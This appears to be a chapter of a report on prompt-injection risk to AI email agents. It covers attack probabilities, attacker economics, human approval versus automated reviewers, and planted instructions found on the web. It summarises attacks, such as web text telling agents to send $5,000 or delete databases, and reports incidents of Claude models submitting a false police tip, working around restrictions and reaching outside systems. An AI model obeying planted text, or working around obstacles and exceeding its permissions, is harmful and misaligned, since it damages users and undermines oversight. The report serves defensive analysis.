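An agent that reads incoming mail can face an attack more than once. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At the competition's lowest success rate, *p* is 0.005. The chance of at least one success is then 39 percent in 100 attempts (1 − 0.995^100) and 92 percent in 500.

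| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The first row shows a hypothetical model five times as resistant as Claude Opus 4.5 was in the competition. Its chance of at least one successful attack reaches 39 percent after 500 attempts instead of 100. That improvement is worth having, but it won't last if attackers can easily send five times as many attacks.

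Here *n* is the number of attacks, not the number of emails. Dziemian and colleagues note that an agent may process thousands of outside items a day, but nearly all of them could be harmless. If Ana's assistant reads 10,000 messages and three contain an attack, *n* is three.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Neither is quite true. Against Claude Opus 4.5, a single attempt at a strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a 38 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99 percent in 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6 percent and 63 percent.

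A likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose each attempt to attack an assistant has a 1 percent chance of success in half of all situations and no chance in the other half. The average success rate is 0.5 percent, so the formula gives a 92 percent chance of at least one success in 500 attempts. But an attacker who picks one situation at random and makes all 500 attempts there has only about a 50 percent chance, because no attack works in half of the situations. The competition results showed a similar pattern, with no successful attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios.

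Real attackers may also do worse because they know less than the participants did, or because someone notices the early failures and blocks the sender. Resending the same text can succeed because a model's output varies, but it isn't equivalent to a fresh attempt. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

Other things push the true figure up. Most importantly, an attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next. A stranger who emails Ana's assistant may get no reply to learn from, but can subscribe to the same product and practise on it. A skilled attacker might also start well above the average rate, as the 4.7 percent rate for strong attacks suggests.

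Some attacks transfer between models, which changes the risk for anyone responsible for many agents. If 500 firms each receive one attack with a 0.5 percent chance of success, the expected number of successes is 2.5, whether or not the results are independent. But when all the firms use similar models and receive the same text, the successes tend to cluster, so most attacks would hit no firms and an occasional one would hit many at once.

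## What does it cost to attack an agent, and whom does that make a target?

Whether two or three successes in 500 attempts justify an attack depends on what it cost to prepare and what each success is worth. Phone exploits that work on updated devices are too expensive to use on office managers like Ana. Attacks on agents look much cheaper, though there is little public evidence of what they cost.

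### A break-even rule

Suppose an attacker spends a fixed amount *F* on preparing an attack, for example by buying an exploit or finding words that work. There are *N* targets, and attacking each of them costs a further *c*. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each success is worth *V* to the attacker. The attack pays when expected income exceeds total cost:

*N·p·V* > *F* + *N·c*

Dividing both sides by *N·p*, the expected number of successes, gives the value that each success must have:

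*V* > *F*/(*N·p*) + *c*/*p*

Two cases with invented figures show how much this threshold can vary. A government buys a phone exploit chain for $5 million and uses it on 50 people, with a 90 percent success rate. It can expect 45 successes, so each must be worth about $111,000, even if using the chain costs nothing. A criminal spends $20,000 in total on a campaign against AI agents and gets five successes, so each needs to be worth only $4,000.

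At a success rate of 0.5 percent, the criminal would have to send about 1,000 emails to get five successes. That is a terrible success rate compared with the phone attack's, but it hardly matters when an email costs almost nothing to send. The criminal can also send more of them:

| Emails sent | Expected successes at 0.5% | Value each success must have |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | $20,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | $4,000 |
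| 10,000 | 50 | $400 |
| 100,000 | 500 | $40 |

The table leaves out *c*, which is reasonable only if the attack is automated. At one cent per email, *c*/*p* adds $2 to the cost of each success. If someone spends $10 worth of time on each target, *c*/*p* adds $2,000, and sending more emails doesn't reduce that.

The rule omits the risk of discovery, which grows with the number of targets and is a major reason governments use phone exploits sparingly. It also treats *V* as a sum of money, but a government that wants to know whom a dissident is meeting may pay far more than any criminal could earn from the same phone.

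### What companies pay to hear about agent flaws

Many software makers pay a reward, called a bug bounty, to researchers who report flaws. Google split its bounty for AI products from its abuse-reporting programme in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. SecurityWeek reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data in one of its flagship products, and up to $15,000 for those that steal sensitive data. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025) lists Gmail, Drive, Calendar and the Gemini apps among the flagship products. Bonuses can raise the maximum to $30,000. By the time the separate programme began, Google had paid researchers more than $430,000 for AI flaws.

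Google raised its top reward for Android flaws to $1.5 million in 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). That is 50 times the maximum for an AI flaw.

OpenAI's bounty for safety problems covers third-party text that can "reliably hijack" a user's agent. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the reward at up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem, although press reports disagree about the maximum. Requiring reliability makes sense because OpenAI has to check each report. But an unreliable attack that works once in 200 attempts could still be profitable for someone who sends 10,000 emails.

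These amounts are weak evidence of what an attack costs. A bounty reflects what a report is worth to the company, and a report about an agent may be worth less because the fix often blocks only one route of attack. Researchers also have other reasons to look for flaws. Aim Labs spent about three months on EchoLeak, and a security company can earn more from publicity than from a bounty. Still, the 50-fold gap is what one would expect if a serious attack on an agent takes much less work than one on a phone.

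Prices from exploit brokers would be better evidence, but their best-known offers are for phones, browsers, messaging apps and office programs, not AI agents. Brokers keep their purchases secret, so they may still be buying attacks on agents.

An attack on an agent would also be hard to sell. Buyers of phone exploits pay extra for reliability and exclusivity, but an attack written in ordinary sentences may work only occasionally, and anyone who receives it can copy it. The company that runs the agent can also change the model overnight, and the attack may stop working without the buyer knowing why. Anyone who can write such an attack may do better to use it than to try to sell it.

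### Why $4.63 isn't the price of an attack

Gray Swan's public competition had $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or $4.63 per success. This figure is hardly comparable to the millions of dollars that brokers offer for phone exploits.

The participants worked for much less than they would charge a client. They competed for prizes, and many probably took part for the challenge or the reputation, so nobody sold an attack for $4.63. If each of the 271,588 attempts took five minutes and the participants wanted $30 an hour (both figures are invented), their time would have cost about $679,000, or $79 per success.

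The number of successes is also a poor measure of what a buyer would get, because it includes many near-copies of the same attack and counts successes against weak models as much as those against strong ones. However, the prize pool also covered the trial round, whose successes Dziemian and colleagues left out of the final results. Including them would have made the average per success even lower.

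Most importantly, the participants started with information that a criminal would have to obtain or do without. A criminal might have to spend days finding out which assistant a firm uses and what it can do, and would then have to find a way to use the stolen data or money.

For every model in the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants needed about as many attempts per success at the end as at the start. But the companies weren't changing their models or blocking attackers during the competition, as they could with a product.

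### What access to a mailbox is worth

Even a cheap attack is only worth making if success is worth something. The best public price for a stolen mailbox comes from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for government agencies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* alleges that i-Soon charged the equivalent of about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it successfully hacked, and extra for analysing the contents.

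*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* attributes the inbox price to analyses of a large leak of i-Soon's internal documents in February 2024, but the indictment is a clearer source. BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), an analysis by Germany's domestic intelligence service, describes a contract for acquiring email accounts and lists tools costing 30,000 to 800,000 yuan (about €3,500 to €103,000), but gives no price per mailbox. The leak does contain at least one price for stolen data. According to researchers quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak*, i-Soon earned $55,000 for data from Vietnam's Ministry of Economy and less for data from other ministries.

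The inbox prices are prosecutors' allegations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's March 2025 announcement, *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking*, the defendants were still at large and no court had yet tested the charges. The $55,000 payment at least suggests that the price range is plausible.

If it is right, even the most expensive inbox would not justify the invented phone attack, which needs $111,000 per success. The cheapest inbox would bring in two and a half times what the invented campaign against agents needs per success. A customer like i-Soon's would then have good reason to try attacking agents, provided the attack got the whole mailbox. EchoLeak would have given the attacker only the material in one Copilot conversation, which might be worth much less.

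The price of a successful hack also has to cover the cost of failed attempts. According to the indictment, i-Soon sent fake sign-in pages to more than 100 email accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency but didn't get into any of them. A former employee also tried and failed to get into about 63 accounts at the Department of Commerce and one of its agencies, partly because that agency required a second proof of identity at sign-in.

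i-Soon's methods were also labour-intensive. Its internal rules told employees not to send messages in batches, because repeated messages are easier to detect, and to chat with a target before sending a link. In the break-even rule, those conversations are part of *c*. An attacker who writes to an agent doesn't have to win its trust over several days, and if the agent is already signed in to the mailbox, the second proof of identity doesn't get in the way.

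But nobody would pay $10,000 for Ana's mailbox. i-Soon's customers wanted the email of foreign ministries, newspapers and critics of the Chinese government. Between 2022 and 2023, the company allegedly got access to about 200 email addresses at an American religious organisation and then had to find an agency that wanted them. An ordinary person's mailbox is worth attacking only if someone can make money from it more cheaply.

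### The case that ordinary people become targets

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models will make this possible. They discuss criminals who use language models rather than attacks on other people's agents, but the economics are similar.

Some attackers go deep, putting a lot of work into one valuable target, such as a bank. Others go wide, doing the same simple thing to millions of people, such as encrypting their files and demanding a ransom. Few can do both, because tailoring an attack to each victim takes a person's time. This protects most people from careful, personal attacks. They may receive a thousand crude scams, but nobody is going to spend a week reading their correspondence.

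A language model can do that reading. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Conventional software for finding sensitive data found slightly more than 300 passwords, and almost a third of its results were false alarms. A language model found over 600, with fewer than 5 percent false alarms. The conventional search cost $1.50. The cheapest models cost roughly $60 to $100, or less than a dollar per employee.

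They then had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe everyone each employee was writing to. From one employee's emails, the model worked out that he was having an affair with a colleague. It did this by comparing how he wrote to two women, so it didn't need a message that mentioned the affair. Running this on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars. A total of $3,000, for example, would be $20 per employee, which an attacker could afford if even a small share of victims would pay to keep a secret.

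Cheaper labour also changes which software is worth attacking. An exploit for an app with 10,000 users costs less than one for an app with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers mostly ignore small apps. Carlini and colleagues had a model check 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, for $270. It flagged 54 as having problems. The researchers confirmed 19, including three serious ones, so finding each serious flaw cost $90 in model use, not counting the researchers' time.

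In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues considered most of these attacks too expensive to be profitable. They expected this to change soon, because the cost of a given level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold in three years. They concluded that many more people would need precautions previously necessary only for officials, dissidents and the rich. Prices have continued to fall since then. The paper also assumed that models were poor at finding new flaws in popular, well-tested software, but Mythos Preview's results on Firefox showed that this is out of date.

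Agents could strengthen this argument. In the Enron experiment, the attacker has to steal the emails and then pay for a model to read them. When an attack makes Ana's own assistant search her mailbox, her firm pays for the reading. Obscurity may also protect a small product less than a small app. Some attacks in Gray Swan's competition worked on several companies' models, so an attacker might not have to start again for each product.

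### Reasons to doubt it

Criminals can already reach millions of people for almost nothing by phishing, and it works. *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering*, a study of leaked i-Soon documents by the French security company HarfangLab, found that i-Soon mostly gained access by phishing and had no apparent ability to develop its own exploits. It still broke into governments and telephone companies around the world. Criminals therefore have no reason to switch to attacking agents unless doing so is more profitable than phishing.

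That is a good argument against expecting a sudden rush of attacks, but a less convincing one for thinking that agents add no risk, because people and agents fail in different circumstances. Training staff to distrust links and requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in can stop phishing without stopping an attack on an assistant that is already signed in. Language models also make phishing cheaper and more personal. Carlini and colleagues cite studies suggesting that models already write targeted phishing emails about as well as human experts. Phishing may already be cheap enough to make ordinary people worth attacking, and agents may give criminals another way to do it.

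A more serious objection is that breaking in was never the difficult part. HarfangLab concluded that i-Soon's main problem was processing the data it had stolen. The company's products included a system that sorted stolen email, searched it for words such as "password" and mapped who knew whom. HarfangLab remarks that a company only builds such a system if it has more data than its analysts can handle. The Justice Department, quoted by The Record, said that much of what the hackers stole didn't interest the Chinese government, and that they sold it to others. If attackers already have more mailboxes than they can use, a cheaper way to get one more isn't worth much to them.

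Language models, however, have made reading and sorting cheap, and HarfangLab expected later versions of i-Soon's system to use such models. Turning information into money is harder for a criminal. Someone who discovers an affair still has to contact the victim, be believed, collect the payment and avoid arrest, and a model helps much less with some of those steps than with reading.

In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues gave a model control of a web page where a customer was logged in to a bank, and it filled in a $500 transfer for about $3 in model use. But the real bank asks the customer to confirm a transfer to a new recipient in a second way, so a thief would still have needed the customer's help. Agents that can pay bills or place orders without asking are therefore especially attractive targets, because an attacker can get money from them without first finding a buyer for stolen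 data.

An agent's maker can also cut a campaign short by fixing the agent on its own servers for all customers at once, as Microsoft did with Copilot. A quick fix reduces *N* in the break-even rule. If the invented campaign stops working after 200 emails instead of 1,000, the attacker can expect one success instead of five, and that success has to be worth $20,000 for the attacker to break even. A large campaign also gives the maker many copies of the attack to notice, a problem i-Soon's rule against batches was meant to avoid.

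This works only if the maker acts quickly, and the fix for EchoLeak took five months. Much of the attacker's preparation may also remain usable after a fix. If new wording gets around the fix, the next campaign's *F* could be much less than $20,000. People who run an agent such as OpenClaw on their own machines also have to install updates themselves, as phone owners do.

Suppose a successful attack redirects one $3,000 payment from a firm like Ana's to the attacker, and the other figures are those of the invented campaign. The attacker breaks even after about 1,330 emails. If banks or suspicious staff stop half the payments, the average success is worth $1,500 and the attacker needs about 2,670. Whether small firms are worth attacking then depends mainly on whether the agent's maker notices the attack before the attacker has sent that many.

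## What is lost when no person looks before the agent acts?

A person can stop an attack on Ana's assistant by leaving the malicious email unopened or refusing an action the assistant proposes, and can limit the damage by noticing it early. The term "human checkpoint" covers all three, but an agent that works on its own weakens them to different degrees. Ana no longer chooses what it opens, she can turn off the approval step, and she usually notices harm later.

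### Choosing, approving and noticing

| Degree | Choosing what the agent reads | Approving an action | Noticing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | Ana decides | Ana is there to answer | Within minutes, if she checks the result |
| Fetched | The agent decides | Ana is there to answer | Within minutes, if she checks the result |
| Scheduled | The agent decides | The agent waits for Ana or acts without her | When she reads its report |
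| Triggered | The sender decides, within Ana's filter | The agent waits for Ana or acts without her | When she next looks, or when someone complains |

Whether the agent asks for approval depends on its settings, not on what starts it. A triggered agent still has an approval step if it is set to "Always ask", while an assistant set to "Never ask" has none, even when Ana is sitting in front of it.

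A zero-click attack on a phone, such as FORCEDENTRY, gives the owner nothing to choose or approve, and usually nothing to notice. If an AI agent asks for approval before it sends anything, its owner has a chance to notice the attack and refuse.

Requiring approval also gives people more time to stop an attack. Suppose the malicious email arrives at three on Sunday morning and Ana gets to work at nine on Monday. If the assistant needs her permission to send a reply, the reply waits 30 hours for her to arrive, and then for as long as she takes to decide. Without that requirement, the assistant may finish before anyone can intervene. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted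 by the user. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. Longer turns leave more time to step in, but they also involve more actions to watch.

It's harder to say how much protection Ana loses when she stops choosing which emails the agent reads, since she might have asked for a summary of the malicious one anyway. But i-Soon told its employees to chat with a target before sending a link, which suggests that persuading a person to open something can take effort.

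### How people supervise agents now

The most detailed figures here come from Anthropic, and many of them describe programmers, who can test an agent's work more easily than Ana can check a letter to a supplier.

For its February study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by customers who build their own agents on its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a program or sending an email. Privacy restrictions kept the researchers from reading the calls, so Claude classified them, labeling 73 percent as involving a person in some way and 0.8 percent as irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Anthropic treats the 73 percent as an upper limit because Claude sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none. But the figure may leave out customers who review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. People were involved in 87 percent of calls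 on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones.

One group of agents in the study, like Ana's, monitors email and alerts people to urgent business messages. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude gave them an average of 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. The low risk score isn't very reassuring, because Claude rated each action separately, and reading an email looks harmless unless you know that a stranger has put instructions in it.

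In Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, people who had used the agent fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By their 750th session, they did so over 40 percent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

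That may be true of programmers at their desks. But users most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical information or a correction (32 percent of interruptions), and another 17 percent of interruptions came because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include suspicion that an outsider had influenced the agent. A user also has to be present to interrupt, so this kind of supervision doesn't help with a task that runs overnight while the user is asleep.

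Approval has since become rarer. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance. Nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything.

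### Is approval just a formality?

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of the requests they see. The newsletter Resilient Cyber titled an article *the human in the loop illusion*. The argument behind such phrases is that if people approve almost everything, an agent that stops asking them is hardly less safe.

The 97 percent approval rate is weak evidence that users approve requests without checking them. If 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person will approve 97 of them. Anthropic's automated reviewer, which can now replace the user's approval, blocked only 0.4 percent of harmless actions in one test, while users refuse 3 percent of requests. The two figures cover different sets of actions, but the reviewer's low rate doesn't show that it wasn't checking. The better measure is how often users refuse dangerous requests.

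Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. An automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

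The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This is **warning fatigue**: people who see many harmless warnings stop reading them. A related problem is **automation bias**, in which people trust a machine's suggestion over their own judgement, or assume that all is well because the machine hasn't given a warning. Fatigue within the session can explain the drop, but not why the testers did so badly at the start. They may have trusted the agent too much, or not understood the commands.

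Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make automated review the default. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own files, so they may have been less careful, but people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. Even if real users caught three times the share of dangerous commands that the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

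So the claim is largely right about frequent requests for technical permissions, because a person who clicks "approve" all day provides little protection. But a little protection may be worth more across many users than to any one of them.

### What a careless person is still worth

The invented campaign against AI agents cost $20,000, and five of its 1,000 emails succeeded. If someone reviews each harmful action before it happens, fewer emails succeed, and each remaining success has to be worth more to the attacker to cover that cost. The catch rates below come from the coding test and would differ for email, so the table is only an illustration.

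| Who reviews the action | Share caught | Successes left | Value each success must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 5 | $4,000 |
| A person who has seen 50 or more requests | 5% | 4.75 | About $4,200 |
| An average person in the test | 13.6% | 4.3 | About $4,600 |
| The automated reviewer | 89% | 0.55 | About $36,400 |

A human reviewer barely changes the attacker's calculation. The automated reviewer changes it a lot, but if emails cost almost nothing to send, the attacker could get back to five successes by sending about 9,100 instead of 1,000.

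That works only if nobody notices, so even careless people help protect against it. If each success is worth $3,000, the attacker breaks even after about seven agents follow the instructions. If seven people each have a 13.6 percent chance of refusing, and they decide independently, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them refuses (1 − 0.864^7). If all seven firms have chosen "Never ask", that chance is zero. A refusal protects only one firm, but if the person also reports the email, the agent's maker can block it for everyone.

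### Asking less often

People do pay attention to some questions. When Claude Code presents a plan and asks whether to go ahead, users reject 39 percent of the plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that the same people don't click "yes" to everything.

This supports a common reply to warning fatigue, which is to ask rarely and only about things that matter. If 0.8 percent of an agent's actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, an assistant that takes 250 actions a day would need to ask about only two of them, which is too few to tire the user.

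Anthropic's coding test suggests that showing people fewer requests isn't enough by itself, because testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few requests. People also need questions they can answer. Ana may not know whether a command is dangerous, but she can probably answer "Send last year's price list to an address you have never written to?" The test didn't include questions like that, so it didn't measure how much better people would do with them.

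Deciding which actions should need a person's approval is also difficult. Sending an email is an obvious candidate, but in EchoLeak the data could leave through a request for an image, which few people would think to include. And approving actions doesn't help if the attack only makes the agent say something false.

Anthropic argues that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from less friction, but its argument fits the evidence on permission requests. It proposes instead that people be able to monitor the agent and intervene when needed. If the agent works while its owner sleeps, the owner would need some way to do this other than watching the screen.

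### Automated reviewers

Anthropic has instead chosen a second layer of software for most of its customers. In August it made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks on the agent. Whenever the agent fetches a web page, a file or a tool's output, a scanner checks it for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds something suspicious. Before the agent takes an action that could do real damage, a separate model compares that action with the user's request and a list of risky kinds of action. This model doesn't receive the outside text or the agent's explanations, so neither can mislead it.

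If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to ask the user. If it has no way to ask, the program stops instead. This is sensible for unattended work, since the agent would otherwise keep trying.

The reviewer can block a harmless action or allow a dangerous one, and reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. Anthropic's reviewer first runs a quick check that blocks anything doubtful, then a more careful check of whatever was blocked. The quick check alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. Adding the careful check reduced that to 0.4 percent, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent in one set of tests and from 1.8 to 5.7 percent in another. Anthropic accepted this increase in order to interrupt people less often.

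| What the reviewer had to judge | Mistake | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' own sessions | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed it | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Allowed it | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the test with paid testers | Allowed it | 11% |

The 17 percent miss rate is the most realistic because it comes from actions taken during real work, but the sample was only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. No attacker was influencing the agent, which had usually been trying too hard to help.

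The rate also depends on how obvious the danger is. In an independent test on 128 deliberately ambiguous cases, the reviewer missed 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* A supplier's request for a document can be similarly ambiguous, and a broad instruction such as "deal with supplier emails" gives the reviewer little to check the action against.

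The best comparison for deliberate attacks comes from Trajectory Labs, which tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in July in a study Anthropic paid for. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, attacks on Codex succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83 percent with OpenAI's automated reviewer switched on. Against Anthropic's newest models at the time, attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time without Anthropic's reviewer and never with it. OpenAI's reviewer therefore cut successful attacks by more than two thirds, while Anthropic's had almost none left to stop. The comparison may be unfair to OpenAI, which released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. All the models also faced a fixed set of attacks developed against an older Claude model, so the zero is weak evidence of how well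 Anthropic's models would resist an attacker who can adapt.

Anthropic also brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for weaknesses. After Anthropic used the findings to improve the reviewer, the reviewer's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Some of those attacks were new to Anthropic, which makes the improvement more convincing than if all of them had been seen before.

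Evidence from ordinary use shows the same pattern but is less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a company's live database. The figure for sessions with automated review was 2.4 percent. Users chose between manual approval and automated review themselves, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

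In the test with paid testers, having a person check what the automated reviewer let through would have helped little. The reviewer allowed 116 dangerous commands, and people refused only six of those. Together they would have caught 89.6 percent of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 percent for the reviewer alone. The commands the reviewer missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too, at least for people clicking through requests at that pace. Anthropic still recommends careful human review where mistakes would be very serious, and the test doesn't contradict that advice, because hardly any of the testers were reviewing carefully.

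### How long harm can go unnoticed

If nobody chooses what an agent reads or approves what it does, someone has to notice the harm afterwards. That can take a long time, even at a company that studies its models closely, as happened when a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during an automated test. The model did this by itself, with no attacker involved.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, but the website didn't contain a description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter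 personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police hadn't known about the tip either, because their website had marked it as spam and it never reached the investigators.

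Anyone who read the form before the model submitted it would have known that the witness didn't exist and could have stopped the submission in seconds. But people can't read every form in a large automated test, and a rule written in advance covers only the cases its author thought of.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude models exploited a flaw to run commands on an outside server, or worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and that most happened because Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. An earlier review had found three more serious incidents, in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic had to go through more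 than 141,000 records to find them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Anthropic has since tried to notice such cases sooner. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, Anthropic also built a tool that blocked all of them when the company tried them again. That is a useful check, but the tool's makers already knew what it had to catch. Anthropic evidently doesn't rely on the tool completely, because the company has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

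Ana could take less or more than seventy-two days to notice an attack. She has far fewer actions to look through than Anthropic, and she may glance at her sent mail every morning, but she has no team looking for strange behaviour. How soon she finds out will also depend on what the attacker wants. If a false memory gets her to pay the paper supplier's next invoice into the wrong account, the real supplier will eventually ask for the money. If the assistant sends a stranger a copy of her price list, nothing will be missing from her files, so she may never find out.

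## What has happened outside the laboratory, and can one attack spread?

The public record of attacks on working agents is incomplete because attacks that nobody notices go unreported. Researchers have found thousands of web pages with instructions planted for AI systems, but most of these instructions are pranks, advertising or attempts to keep bots away. Far fewer are meant to steal money or data, and cases of confirmed harm are rarer still. The best-documented case is a tampered release of the coding tool Cline in February 2026, but the evidence that an AI agent let the attacker in, though good, is circumstantial.

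### Text planted on the web

The largest count comes from an academic paper, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for about 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then checked the matches, partly by hand, because tutorials and news stories contain the same phrases. That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Results from two search engines for internet-connected servers raised the total to 15,387.

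| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Obtaining secrets | 13 |

The rows add up to more than the total because some instructions had several purposes. Of the 13 meant to extract secrets, nine targeted only the AI system's own hidden instructions.

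Website operators had placed about 78 percent of the instructions on their own sites, so much of what the researchers found reflects a dispute between those operators and the companies that collect their pages. The most common instruction, with 3,504 copies, was for AI readers to return random numbers.

People also copy these texts from one another. 54 templates account for 95 percent of the instructions, and about two thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an instruction at that time. A text that worked well against agents could presumably spread through copying alone.

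To test whether the instructions have any effect, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them and had 13 models summarise the pages, each supplied in four formats. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6 percent). Small models reading plain text obeyed most often, in 8 percent of runs. In six runs the model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway. Some of the low rates are misleading because a quarter of the runs on unprocessed pages ended in an error, often when the page was too long for the model. The test involved only summaries, so it doesn't measure how often an agent with tools would do something harmful.

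This search could find only known phrases on public pages. It would have missed unusual wording, most text in other languages, and pages that show hostile text only to AI agents. It also didn't cover email, which is what Ana's assistant mostly reads.

In April 2026, Google reported similar results from a search of the same web archive. It found mostly pranks, promotion, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to deter bots. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Google sells AI assistants, so it has an interest in reporting that attackers aren't very good yet, but the academic count supports its finding.

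Google also reported that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't say how many pages were in the category, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

### Attempts to steal from agents

In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, described 12 live cases of indirect prompt injection on websites. One site contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Another advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an automated ad checker to approve the page. Unit 42 concluded that attackers are actively using the technique, but it knows of no confirmed case in which such a page got past a deployed ad checker.

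Unit 42 rates severity by what the text's author seems to want. A hidden line telling AI readers to delete their database therefore counts as critical, even if no agent is likely to obey it. In Unit 42's data, the goal was data destruction in 14.2 percent of cases and only irrelevant output in 28.6 percent. Google had found similar text and thought it potentially devastating but, much like the pranks, unlikely to succeed. I think Google's assessment is a better guide to present risk. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these pages, and a rating based on intent makes them look more dangerous than they have so far proved.

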